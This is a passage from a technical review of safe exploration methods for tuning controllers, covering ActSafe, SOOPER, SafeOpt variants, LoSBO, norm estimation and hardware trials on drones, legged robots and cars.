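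After each episode, ActSafe considers all dynamics within its model's confidence intervals plausible. In its practical form, it treats a policy as safe if the expected cost stays within the limit even under the worst of these dynamics. ActSafe first runs safe policies that visit the states and actions about which the model is most uncertain. As the model improves, the worst case becomes less severe and more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward. It uses LB-SGD to find policies that meet the limit, and runs this search inside the model, where a bad trial does no real damage.

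As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected total cost within the limit. They also prove that ActSafe comes close to the best policy reachable by a given number of expansions. Both results assume that the dynamics' RKHS norm has a known bound and that the cost and dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

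With a Gaussian process, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole. A version that planned using the model's average prediction did incur costs, so planning for the worst case clearly improved safety, but it also led to lower final rewards.

Camera images produce too much data for a Gaussian process, so in ActSafe, As and colleagues replaced it with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed. Untrained networks cannot predict which actions are unsafe, so ActSafe first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, it still broke the safety limit in Safety Gym, but far less than the methods it was compared with. On a real robot, somebody would have to supervise those steps or obtain the data elsewhere.

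### A cautious policy in place of the starting set

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, also learns the dynamics but replaces *S*₀ with a single cautious policy, called the prior policy. It can come from a simulator or recorded data, and must be safe under every model of the dynamics that is plausible at the start. The requirement is stricter than for a member of *S*₀, which only needs to be safe from the usual starting state, because the learner may hand control to the prior policy in any state. The prior policy's expected cost from every state must therefore be no higher than the best policy's.

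Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the learner takes this action and the prior policy takes all later ones. If the total is below the limit, the learner acts. Otherwise, the prior policy acts. The estimate comes from the learned model, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain.

This rule can handle accumulated costs, which GoSafeOpt cannot. The electric car in the earlier example starts with 10 kWh in its battery. If it has used 3 kWh and the estimate for the rest of the trip is 6.5 kWh, the total is 9.5 kWh and the learner can continue. If the learner's next action would raise the total to 10 kWh or more, the prior policy takes over.

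However, the estimate of the remaining cost is an average over random disturbances. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They do not prove that the cost of every individual run stays within the limit, and they leave strict limits on particular states to future work.

SOOPER also avoids a separate exploration phase by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward and optimising both together. ActSafe ignores reward while it explores, so it may perform badly during that phase. When a simulated run ends in a handover, SOOPER credits it with a cautious estimate of the prior policy's remaining reward, so the learner avoids handovers only when it can do better. Under the theorem's assumptions, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

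Wendl and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. They trained each prior policy on altered dynamics, then let SOOPER continue on the true ones. In all five tasks, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Its average cost also stayed within the limit when it controlled a cart and pole from camera images, and when the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task. In most of these tests, each cost was an average over 128 runs, so some runs may have exceeded the limit. The theorem assumes reliable confidence intervals, but the experiments used the disagreement between neural networks instead.

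### Which methods keep the full guarantee?

SafeOpt needs no model of the dynamics, protects every experiment and gives its guarantee before a policy runs. The methods for larger policies compare as follows, provided their assumptions hold:

| Method | Largest policy tested | Model of the dynamics | Guarantee before each experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLineBO | 10 parameters in simulation | none | safe with high probability |
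| SafeOpt-HD | 48 parameters | simulator, to narrow the search | that of the safe optimiser it uses |
| LB-SGD on the system itself | 20 parameters | none | safe with high probability |
| LB-SGD in a learned model | about 588,400 parameters | learned | none |
| CPO | neural network | none | average cost approximately within the limit |
| ActSafe | neural network | learned | average cost within the limit |
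| SOOPER | neural network | learned | average cost within the limit |

SafeLineBO and LoS-GP-UCB meet all three conditions, as does LB-SGD when it is run on the system itself. SafeOpt-HD nearly meets them, since it uses a simulator only to narrow the search. None of these methods has a demonstrated guarantee for a policy the size of a typical neural network.

ActSafe and SOOPER drop two of the conditions, because they learn the dynamics and limit only the average cost. Since costs are never negative, an average limit of zero would rule out nearly all failures, but a machine with random disturbances may have no policy that meets that limit. So where a single failure would destroy the machine, a controller with ten well-chosen parameters can have a stronger guarantee than a neural network, even if the network could eventually perform better.

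LB-SGD could in principle train a neural network without a learned model by estimating gradients from batches of real runs, as CPO does. Usmanova and colleagues note that such estimates meet LB-SGD's assumptions. But the estimates vary so much from batch to batch that training would take a very large number of runs, and the safety limit would again apply to the average cost.

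## What happens when the assumptions are wrong?

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on numbers that the engineer must supply, above all the norm bound *B*, the Lipschitz constant *L* and the noise level. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, often a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical values can make the confidence intervals so wide that the search never leaves its starting set. A fixed β of 2 usually lets the search expand, but the proof of safety no longer applies. The engineer can't tune β by trial and error either, because that would mean risking unsafe experiments.

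### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of one parameter, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed inside μ ± 2σ over the whole range. On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for a count with that average. Most functions must therefore have left the interval either very rarely or nearly always, and an engineer tuning a single machine cannot know which kind of function that machine has.

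A function can leave the interval without causing an unsafe experiment. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range, and far from them, where the interval is roughly 0 ± 2, a function can leave it without the algorithm certifying any policy. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt, with a valid Lipschitz constant and a safety threshold slightly below each function's average value. With β = 2, 3.95% of runs included an unsafe experiment. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did.

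They then replaced the fixed β with the determinant formula described earlier, which uses *B* and the data collected so far. They call this version Real-β-SafeOpt. With δ = 0.01, they tried it with the true norm of 10, an underestimate and an overestimate:

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
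| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

With the correct *B*, no run was unsafe, but almost a third never left the starting set. With *B* = 2.5, the failure rate on the worst function was 13 times the theorem's limit of δ = 1%, which applies to each function separately, although the average rate was 0.86%. Doubling the correct *B* kept every run safe, but more than two thirds never left the starting set. An engineer who is unsure of *B* therefore can't simply choose a very large value.

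Fiedler and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare the performance of Real-β-SafeOpt with that of hand-tuned versions. If someone found the fixed β by trial and error, the comparison should include the unsafe trials. If they chose it out of habit, the search is cautious but has no safety guarantee.

### Why the norm is hard to bound

An engineer may know that raising a gain by one unit changes a robot arm's clearance by at most 2 cm, but there is no established way to turn such knowledge into a bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed several exact mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that converts realistic engineering knowledge into a usable upper bound.

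The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of some simple functions under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. For sin(2π*a*), with *a* between −1 and 1, the norms are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. The function |*a*|, which has a kink at zero, has a norm of 1.5 under the roughest kernel and infinity under the other two.

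Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm. In the earlier example, an exact measurement of *g*(0) = 2 and a bound of *B* = 3 were enough to certify policy 0.5 as safe. But that measurement implies only that the norm is at least 2. If *g*(0.5) is actually −0.5, policy 0.5 is unsafe and the norm is at least 5.2, but the learner would discover that *B* was too low only by running that policy.

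Estimating *L* is circular in the same way. The slope between two measurements is only a lower bound on the steepest slope, and the steepest part may lie just outside the safe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the state slowly returns to rest, and with *a* = 1.0001 it moves away exponentially. Performance that depends on the distance from rest can change sharply between these two values, and measurements from well inside the stable range may give little warning.

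### Safety from a slope and a noise bound

LoSBO certifies policies using only *L* and a limit on the noise, so it doesn't need the norm. Suppose a run gives a safety reading of 1.5, the noise never exceeds 0.2, and *L* is 1. The true value is then at least 1.3, so every policy within a distance of 1.3 is safe. This rule doesn't use β or the kernel, so the engineer can change them during a search without affecting safety.

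A safe policy can still give a reading that looks unsafe. If its true value is 0.1 and the noise is −0.2, the sensor shows −0.1, which might trigger an emergency stop. Where false alarms are a serious problem, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise allowance. In the example, this reduces the certified distance from 1.3 to 1.1. Every newly certified policy then has a true value of at least 0.2, so noise can't push its reading below zero.

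In a comparison with 20 experiments per run, LoSBO used the doubled allowance and β = 2. It had no unsafe runs and reached a higher final performance than Real-β-SafeOpt, even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the true norm. LoSBO could explore optimistically because its safety didn't depend on the confidence intervals.

The test conditions suited LoSBO. The noise never exceeded 0.01, so allowing for the worst case in every reading made LoSBO only slightly more cautious. A noisier sensor would make it more cautious, because it certifies policies from single readings and cannot average them as a Gaussian process does. The researchers also calculated *L* from the test functions, which an engineer can't do. The proof that SafeOpt eventually finds a near-optimal policy doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some unusual functions properly, though they never saw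 this happen.

Tokmak and colleagues object that *L* and the noise bound are also unknown, and that estimating *L* is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are right if the estimate has to come from experiments. But an engineer can check a proposed slope against the physics of the machine or a detailed simulation, which is much harder to do for a proposed norm.

### Estimating the norm during the search

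*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) introduced a safe search that estimates the norm from its own measurements. It also estimates separate norms for parts of the parameter range, since a single norm for the whole range can be needlessly large. The 2025 algorithm by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues develops both ideas and adds a proof of safety for the whole search.

Each time it needs a new *B*, this algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that match the measurements to within random noise. It calculates their norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as *B*. With the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80. A small neural network, trained on functions with known norms, supplies a minimum value for *B*, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

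Instead of requiring a known *B*, the theorem assumes that the norms of the true function and the generated functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true function's distribution, so they say that their generated functions act as a prior belief and that the setting is essentially Bayesian. If the machine's safety function is rougher than most of the generated functions, *B* can be too low however many functions the algorithm generates.

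The guarantee was also weaker in the paper's experiments. The settings allowed a 10% chance that *B* is too low and a 1% chance that the intervals fail even with a valid *B*. The search is then safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This bound holds with only 99% confidence because it depends on the random functions the algorithm generated.

The algorithm underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10, well within the 10% allowance. But Tokmak and colleagues built these functions in much the same way as the algorithm generates its own, so the test could hardly reveal a mismatch between the two kinds.

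To explore faster, the algorithm also estimates a separate norm inside each of several small cubes around every tested policy. A steep drop far outside a cube then doesn't make the search inside it more cautious. Each cube can also have its own fine grid, which helps when there are many parameters. The safety proof requires the assumption about random draws to hold in every cube.

On a one-parameter function with a norm of 5, the algorithm found the maximum without an unsafe experiment. SafeOpt ran unsafe experiments when its assumed bound on the norm was *B* = 1, and failed to find the maximum in the available time with *B* = 25. A value nearer to 5 might have worked well, so the comparison shows the effect of a bad guess rather than a general weakness of SafeOpt.

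For each of six simulated control tasks, Tokmak and colleagues also trained a neural-network policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, then changed the simulator, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. The safe search had to improve the policy by adding a constant correction to each of its one to eight actions. The new algorithm improved performance in all six tasks without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt with a small *B* often violated the limit, for example by crashing the lander, and with a large *B* it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The new algorithm also tuned two controller gains for a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. Tokmak and colleagues have not proved that the new algorithm finds a near-optimal policy.

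### Extrapolating the norm

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm in a way that does not need random functions. They start from the function *s* with the smallest norm that passes through a set of exact measurements. The norms satisfy

‖*g*‖² = ‖*s*‖² + ‖*g* − *s*‖².

The first term on the right is easy to calculate from the measurements, but the second is unknown. As the measurements become denser, ‖*s*‖² rises towards ‖*g*‖² and the unknown term shrinks. If *g* is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, it shrinks at least as fast as a power of *h*, the largest distance from any policy to the nearest measured one. Approximation theory calls this faster-than-usual convergence superconvergence. The method calculates ‖*s*‖² for several increasingly dense sets of points and fits the curve *c* − *c′h*^β, where β is an exponent, not the confidence multiplier. The estimated norm is √*c*,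 since *c* is the curve's value at *h* = 0.

This estimate is sometimes slightly too low, so a second algorithm aims for an upper bound. It measures how much *s* changes from one set of points to the next, fits a curve to those changes and uses it to estimate the total change still to come.

Both algorithms were very accurate on simple functions with known norms. For sin(2π*a*) and the roughest kernel, the true norm is 4.49880. The ordinary estimate was 4.49859, and the intended upper bound was 4.49873, which is also too low, by less than 0.002%. Wenzel and colleagues describe both algorithms as partly heuristic because the theory concerns infinitely dense measurements, while the algorithms use a finite number.

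The method replaces a known *B* with an assumption of slightly extra smoothness, but it also needs exact measurements across the whole range, including at unsafe policies. A search on a real machine can't meet these conditions, since it would have to run the unsafe policies to learn the norm. The tests used up to 513 points for one parameter and 6,561 for two. The theory doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel.

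The method does suit problems where someone can safely calculate the function on a computer. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor's controller, which has to solve an optimisation problem at every time step. A faster approximation could replace this controller if its error has a guaranteed limit, and calculating that limit requires the norm. They estimated the norm at about 46, then built an approximation from 50 random points and checked the error limit on a 100 × 100 grid, where they found no violation. An engineer could perhaps estimate *B* for a safe search in the same way from a good simulator, but the estimate would be only as reliable as the simulator.

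### Noise that varies or has heavy tails

The usual formulas for β assume that the noise is *R*-sub-Gaussian with the same *R* for every policy. Real noise can vary between policies, as when an aggressive controller shakes the sensor. It can also have heavy tails, with very large errors more common than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces this assumption with a noise model that a computer can sample from, but it still requires a known norm.

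In each round, the algorithm draws noise samples from the model and uses the largest absolute value as a bound on the noise in the next measurement. With a single function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 samples in the first round and 171 in the 200th. In any given round, the noise has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the bound. A new formula for β then combines the bounds from all rounds.

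The new formula is cautious because it allows for every error being as large as its bound and for the errors combining in the worst way. If all the bounds are equal, the noise term in β grows roughly with the square root of the number of experiments, so it increases about tenfold between the first and the hundredth. If β grows too fast, the intervals may never become narrow enough for the search to finish. The paper doesn't prove that this can't happen, but β grew slowly enough in a simulated task with a Franka arm.

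With ordinary bounded noise, the algorithm performed about as well as the standard one. In another test, the noise had heavy tails and grew in proportion to the policy parameter. The standard intervals led to a safety violation and the new ones didn't. However, the standard method used a noise level of *R* = 0.00001, while the scale of the actual noise reached 0.2 at the top of the parameter range. The result is therefore mainly evidence of the danger of a badly wrong noise level, and is little evidence of the effect of heavy tails. In the simulated Franka task, the algorithm tuned two parameters over 200 iterations without a violation, under the assumption of ordinary Gaussian noise.

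### Random functions in place of both bounds

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* does not use *B* or *L*. It generates random functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values as the interval. The engineer chooses the building blocks of these functions and the distribution of their random weights. The theorem instead assumes that, given the measurements, the true function is another draw from the same distribution as the generated ones.

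The number of functions affects both safety and computation. In an example with 1,000 candidate policies, the standard theory requires 21,338 random functions to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the true function leaves the interval with a probability of at most 10%. Using that many functions makes the interval wide, but only 41 of them touched its edges. A more recent theory, which takes into account how many functions touch the edges, required only 674 functions for the same guarantee and gave a narrower interval over most of the range.

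The algorithm then tuned two gains of a real pendulum. In 20 iterations it markedly reduced the pendulum's oscillation and never broke a limit. The 10% allowance applies separately at each iteration, so a user with a fragile machine would need a much smaller allowance.

The paper also shows intervals around a function built from step-shaped pieces, which give it sudden jumps. The intervals contained the function, but the generated functions were built from the same pieces. The paper leaves to future work how the method performs when the engineer chooses the wrong model.

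### Wrong kernels and length scales

Both the predictions and the meaning of *B* depend on the kernel. In the earlier one-measurement example with β = 2, the learner could certify policies up to 0.82 away from the tested one. That calculation depends only on the distance divided by the length scale, so quadrupling the length scale extends the certified range to 3.28 without any new data.

Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt using Matérn kernels, with the model's length scale four times too long but *B* kept at the correct norm for the true length scale. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function can't have a lower failure rate than the average, but both are about ten times the 1% limit set by δ.

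With the squared exponential kernel, overestimating the length scale can leave no valid value of *B*. For example, a single bump with a length scale of 1 has a finite norm if the model's length scale is below √2, or about 1.41, and an infinite norm otherwise. Overestimating the length scale by half, at 1.5, therefore makes the norm infinite, and no finite *B* can bound it.

When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale five times too short, both Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO performed worse than when it was four times too long. Using the wrong type of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference to performance. The researchers suspect the length scale matters more than the type of kernel here. None of these errors can affect LoSBO's safety.

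Engineers often adjust the length scale as results come in, but Fiedler and colleagues say that theoretical guarantees for this are emerging only slowly. If a safety function is gentle inside the safe region and steep outside it, a length scale fitted to early measurements from the safe region will be too long. Tokmak and colleagues describe a method from 2019 that gradually shortens the length scale and raises *B* until the model can represent the true function. The method offers no safety guarantee, and the learner can't tell when the model has reached that point.

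### When a safe policy stops being safe

All the methods so far assume that *f* and *g* stay the same throughout the search. Real machines wear out, carry different loads and work at different temperatures. SafeOpt is badly suited to such changes, because its lower bounds never fall and its certified set never shrinks. If the starting policy becomes unsafe after a month, SafeOpt will still treat it as safe.

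*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to this problem. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, treats time as another input to the Gaussian process. The kernel multiplies a term for the distance between policies by a term for the time between measurements, so an old result affects current predictions less than a recent one. The engineer also supplies a limit *D* on how much any safety value can change in one time step.

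Before each new experiment, TVSafeOpt widens every old confidence interval by *D* at both ends, then keeps the part that overlaps with the model's new interval. It certifies a policy *a′* if, for every constraint, some previously certified policy *a* satisfies

*l*(*a*) − *L* · |*a* − *a′*| − *D* ≥ 0.

Suppose a policy has a lower bound of 0.5 and *D* is 0.1. If no new measurement supports it, the bound falls by 0.1 at each step, to 0.1 after four steps. At the fifth step it reaches zero, which is less than *D*, so the bound can no longer certify even the policy itself. To keep a policy certified, the learner has to keep measuring it or its neighbours. If no certified policies remain, the algorithm stops, and the engineer needs some other safe way to run the machine.

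Li, Zagorowska and colleagues prove that every policy TVSafeOpt runs is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that *B*, *L* and *D* are valid. They prove near-optimality only for periods in which the problem stops changing for long enough. A gradual process such as wear may have a known maximum rate on which to base *D*, but a broken bearing can change the machine's behaviour far more in one step than that *D* would allow, and the safety guarantee would then fail.

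The first test of TVSafeOpt used an artificial problem with two parameters, where the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth every 50 time steps. The starting policy was unsafe at steps 30 and 170. TVSafeOpt had removed it from the certified set at both times, while SafeOpt still listed it as safe. Over the whole run, TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best possible performance was 77% smaller than SafeOpt's.

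The results were less favourable in a simulated station with three gas compressors, where the aim was to meet a changing demand for gas with as little power as possible. TVSafeOpt's certified sets still contained some unsafe settings, though 74% fewer than SafeOpt's. TVSafeOpt's sets also covered 40% less of the true safe region than SafeOpt's, and its total shortfall in performance was 75% larger. When conditions change quickly, old measurements soon lose their value, and the algorithm has to exclude many settings that are still safe.

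If the engineer can measure what is changing, such as the outdoor temperature, the model can include it as an input. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues note that the existing guarantees for this approach assume a safe starting set for each value of that input. The guarantees also require each value to recur often, so they do not apply when the input is time, because no moment recurs. Another method restarts the search from a backup policy when it detects a change. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues warn that this method may not detect every change, which could lead to unsafe experiments.

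The problem a machine faces can also change because other machines are learning at the same time. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) consider groups of machines, such as vehicles in a convoy, that tune their own controllers to improve a shared score. Each machine has access only to its own parameters and those of its neighbours. If a machine further away changes its controller, those parameters give a different score even though they haven't changed.

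Their algorithm uses time as a proxy for the settings that a machine can't observe. The time part of its kernel models changes as gradual at the beginning, when every machine has few certified policies, and at the end, when all of them are converging on their best ones. It allows more abrupt changes in the middle, when the machines explore most. The researchers demonstrated the algorithm in numerical examples and a simulated convoy. It still requires a valid norm bound, now for a function that also depends on the unobserved settings.

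## How has safe policy search performed on real machines?

Most published hardware trials of safe policy search report no safety violations. The trials are small, though, often a few dozen experiments on one machine. In most of them, engineers chose β and the kernel settings by judgement, so the safety theorems don't strictly apply.

### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

The first of these trials used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* describes it, and Berkenkamp and colleagues report the same flights in their longer paper. The drone's built-in controller is proprietary, so the researchers had no model of it. They tuned an outer controller that told the drone how far to tilt:

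tilt = *k*₁ · (position − target) + *k*₂ · velocity.

The policy parameters were the two gains, *k*₁ and *k*₂. Each could range from −0.6 to 0.1, and the search grid had 10,000 combinations. In each flight the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a weighted score penalised its errors and control effort over five seconds.

The search started with both gains at −0.4. The drone flew stably with these settings but performed poorly, and lower gains made it unstable. Positive gains were certain to cause a crash, and the researchers deliberately left them in the range. The only safety constraint was a minimum score. They meant to set it slightly below the starting score, because a limit equal to that score would have left no margin for certifying neighbouring gains. (The published formula puts the limit slightly above the starting score, which would make the starting gains unsafe, so it probably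 contains a sign error.)

None of the 30 flights fell below the limit. The first three tested gains close to the starting ones, later flights tested a wider range to expand the certified set, and the last ones refined the search in the best region. The final gains moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target, but neither paper gives the improvement as a percentage. A laptop chose each new setting in less than a second, so the flights could continue without human intervention.

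Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain and the controller is unstable. This comparison is hypothetical, because the researchers don't report flying that setting and a sensible engineer would have removed the positive gains beforehand. Luck is unlikely to explain the clean record, though. About 27% of the candidates have at least one positive gain, and if all of those crash, 30 random choices would have about a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding them.

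The next controller had two different parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio, which started at 0.9 and 0.8. With performance as the only constraint, this controller crashed after the search had certified as safe time constants as low as 0.3, which make the drone react very aggressively. The added limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity was tight, because the one-metre move is hard to fly while staying below 0.4. Even good settings had a margin of less than 0.1, but the search stayed within the limit.

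### From one speed to another

Berkenkamp and colleagues then had the drone follow a point moving at 1 metre per second around a circle of radius 1 metre. They limited the tracking error to 0.2 metres and kept the limit on angular velocity. With the starting settings, the drone lagged behind the point and flew too small a circle. The search found settings that let the drone track the point much better, and no flight broke either limit.

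They next wanted to fly the circle faster. A new search at each speed would waste the earlier results, but reusing the best settings would be dangerous because aggressive settings that are safe at 1 metre per second become unsafe at higher speeds. They therefore treated speed as a context, a condition that affects the result but that the search does not choose. The Gaussian process takes the speed *z* as an extra input and predicts μ(*a*, *z*) and σ(*a*, *z*). The algorithm certifies a policy at a given speed only if the lower bound of every safety constraint is at least zero at that speed.

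The kernel determines how far a result carries over to other speeds. Its length scale for speed was 0.25 metres per second. If the speed part was the same type of Matérn kernel as the rest, the correlation between results 0.1 metres per second apart is 0.85, but the correlation between results at 1 and 1.8 metres per second is only 0.03. The drone therefore had to speed up gradually. The researchers always chose the highest speed at which they could use the model to certify at least one setting as safe, flew at that speed, and used the new data to certify settings at slightly higher speeds.

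They reached 1.8 metres per second in this way without breaking a limit. The best settings at that speed were less aggressive than those at 1 metre per second and only just met the limit on tracking error. No setting met that limit at higher speeds. The paper gives no flight counts for the circle experiments.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also extended their safety theorem to contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every experiment is safe in every context, provided that the algorithm already has a certified policy for each context it encounters. The researchers could meet this condition because their context was speed, which they chose themselves. If the context were a draining battery, the algorithm might reach a charge level for which it had no certified policy, and it would have to stop and query an expert.

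### A walking robot

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to the Unitree Go1 robot dog. Its controller plans movements with a simplified model of the robot that leaves out joint friction and the behaviour of the motors. Feedback with six gains corrects the resulting errors, and the researchers tuned these gains to make the robot follow its planned movements as closely as possible.

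Widmer and colleagues extended GoSafeOpt to contexts. They used the gait as the context because the best gains depend on it, and described each gait with five numbers: the share of each stride that a foot spends on the ground, the duration of a stride, and the timing of three legs relative to the fourth. Each gait has its own certified set and backups, so the engineer must supply safe starting gains for every gait. Robots of this kind usually measure their state 500 to 1,000 times per second, which suits GoSafeOpt's switching rule because the state can change only slightly between checks.

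On the real robot, the algorithm tuned a trot and a crawl in 50 learning steps each, with no unsafe experiments. Daneshmand and colleagues' simulated Go1 fell more than 17,000 times in an average training run with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it had to learn to walk from scratch, whereas the real robot already had a working controller.

### Steering a car

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the steering controller of a self-driving test car. Each experiment was one lap of a test track. The objective was to follow a target path as closely as possible, and the constraints included staying on the track.

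Menn and colleagues' algorithm extends LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own Lipschitz constant and noise bound. As with LoSBO, safety doesn't depend on the kernel, so they could refit the kernel during the search. In simulation the algorithm performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC. On the real car it improved the starting controller without violating a constraint. They describe the car experiment as the first use of a LoSBO-type method on a real machine.

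In an earlier study on a race car, Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) reported safety violations even though they tuned only one parameter, which should be the easiest case. Stenger and colleagues attribute the violations to badly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. The race-car team had used β = 2 and a Matérn kernel with short length scales, much the same settings that were cautious enough in the quadrotor flights. Engineers may not be able to tell from the measurements available before a search whether such settings are cautious enough for their machine.

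### Accelerators, drives and patients

Kirschner and colleagues' trial on the Swiss Free Electron Laser was by far the fastest, but it is weak evidence of safety. The only limit it tested was the minimum pulse energy, and falling below that does much less harm than crashing a drone.

Stenger and colleagues also describe work by König and colleagues (2021), who used safe search with contexts on a physical rotary drive, a motor system that turns a load to precise positions, again with β = 2. König and colleagues also considered a drive whose friction-like damping drifts over time, but tested this only in simulation. The same group later worked on high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry.

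The main evidence for nerve stimulation is still StageOpt's spinal cord trial with one patient. Stenger and colleagues list one other neurostimulation study, by Laferrière and colleagues (2020), but it used ordinary Bayesian optimisation with no safety rule during the search.

### Mobile networks, in simulation

Castell Blasco and Bouton describe their 2026 work as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation in mobile networks, but they tested it only in a simulator. They combined five artificial city maps with three traffic levels to get 15 networks, and ran each search from 10 safe starting points with β = 2.

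The method uses data from similar antennas, with a context value that keeps the algorithm from relying on those data too much. This value is 1 for an antenna's own measurements. For measurements from another antenna, it is the correlation between the two antennas, so the model treats data from a weakly related antenna as less informative.

With data from well-matched antennas, the method found the best tilt about seven iterations sooner than SafeOpt-MC. On a live network, where each test can take a day, that would save about a week. The two methods performed much more similarly for beam width. Data from poorly matched antennas neither improved nor harmed performance.

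The test provides limited evidence about a live network for two reasons. The researchers rescaled each function using its true minimum and maximum, which they knew only because they had simulated every setting. Their comparison also measured the best performance found after each iteration, not how often a setting left too many users without a usable signal.

### How engineers use the method

Stenger and colleagues' September 2026 review covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers directly on hardware. It lists 16 of them, or about 15%, under safe exploration, while 57 used the basic method with no extensions. Matching the 16 to the review's list of application areas gives this breakdown:

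| Area | Hardware studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

(The areas add up to 112 because some studies appear in more than one.)

The count of 16 is too low, because the list omits the test car, which the review mentions elsewhere, as well as GoSafeOpt's robot-arm trial and the spinal cord trial. The review doesn't claim to be exhaustive outside the main robotics and control venues. Even so, safe search seems to be uncommon in medicine, where many of the studies tuned exoskeletons and artificial limbs while people wore them.

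Most of the safe policy search studies set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3. They most often used a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and short length scales, both cautious choices.

Many teams also fixed the kernel settings before the search. For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, Stenger and colleagues recommend refitting them as data arrive. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept them fixed, because settings fitted to data the search itself selected can produce intervals that miss the true function. The engineer must then know good values in advance, and Stenger and colleagues say it is often unclear how to find such values for a truly unknown machine. They call for someone to demonstrate, outside the laboratory, how to choose β and the kernel settings before the first experiment.

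### Why the results are hard to compare

Each team picks its own machine, starting policy, safety limits and kernel settings, so a method may do well only because the task suits its assumptions. Machine learning researchers can test their algorithms on public benchmarks, but Stenger and colleagues found few realistic ones for controller tuning. They have started a collection called TuneControl, which contains 34 variants of two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling the water level in connected tanks.

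One study tuned four parameters of a cart-and-pole controller with three rules for choosing experiments, running each rule 20 times with 40 experiments per run. The median final costs were 4,310, 4,321 and 4,357 (lower is better). The middle half of the results spanned 48, 165 and 250 units respectively, and the differences between the three rules were not statistically significant. A hardware team that can run each algorithm only three times could easily rank such rules in the wrong order.

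Comparing safety is harder still, because studies define it differently. Menn and colleagues' method guarantees that no lap will break a limit if its bounds are right. SafeOpt with a theoretical β guarantees this with high probability, while SafeOpt with β = 2 is cautious but has no such guarantee. All three may have zero violations in a short trial.

### What a clean record can show

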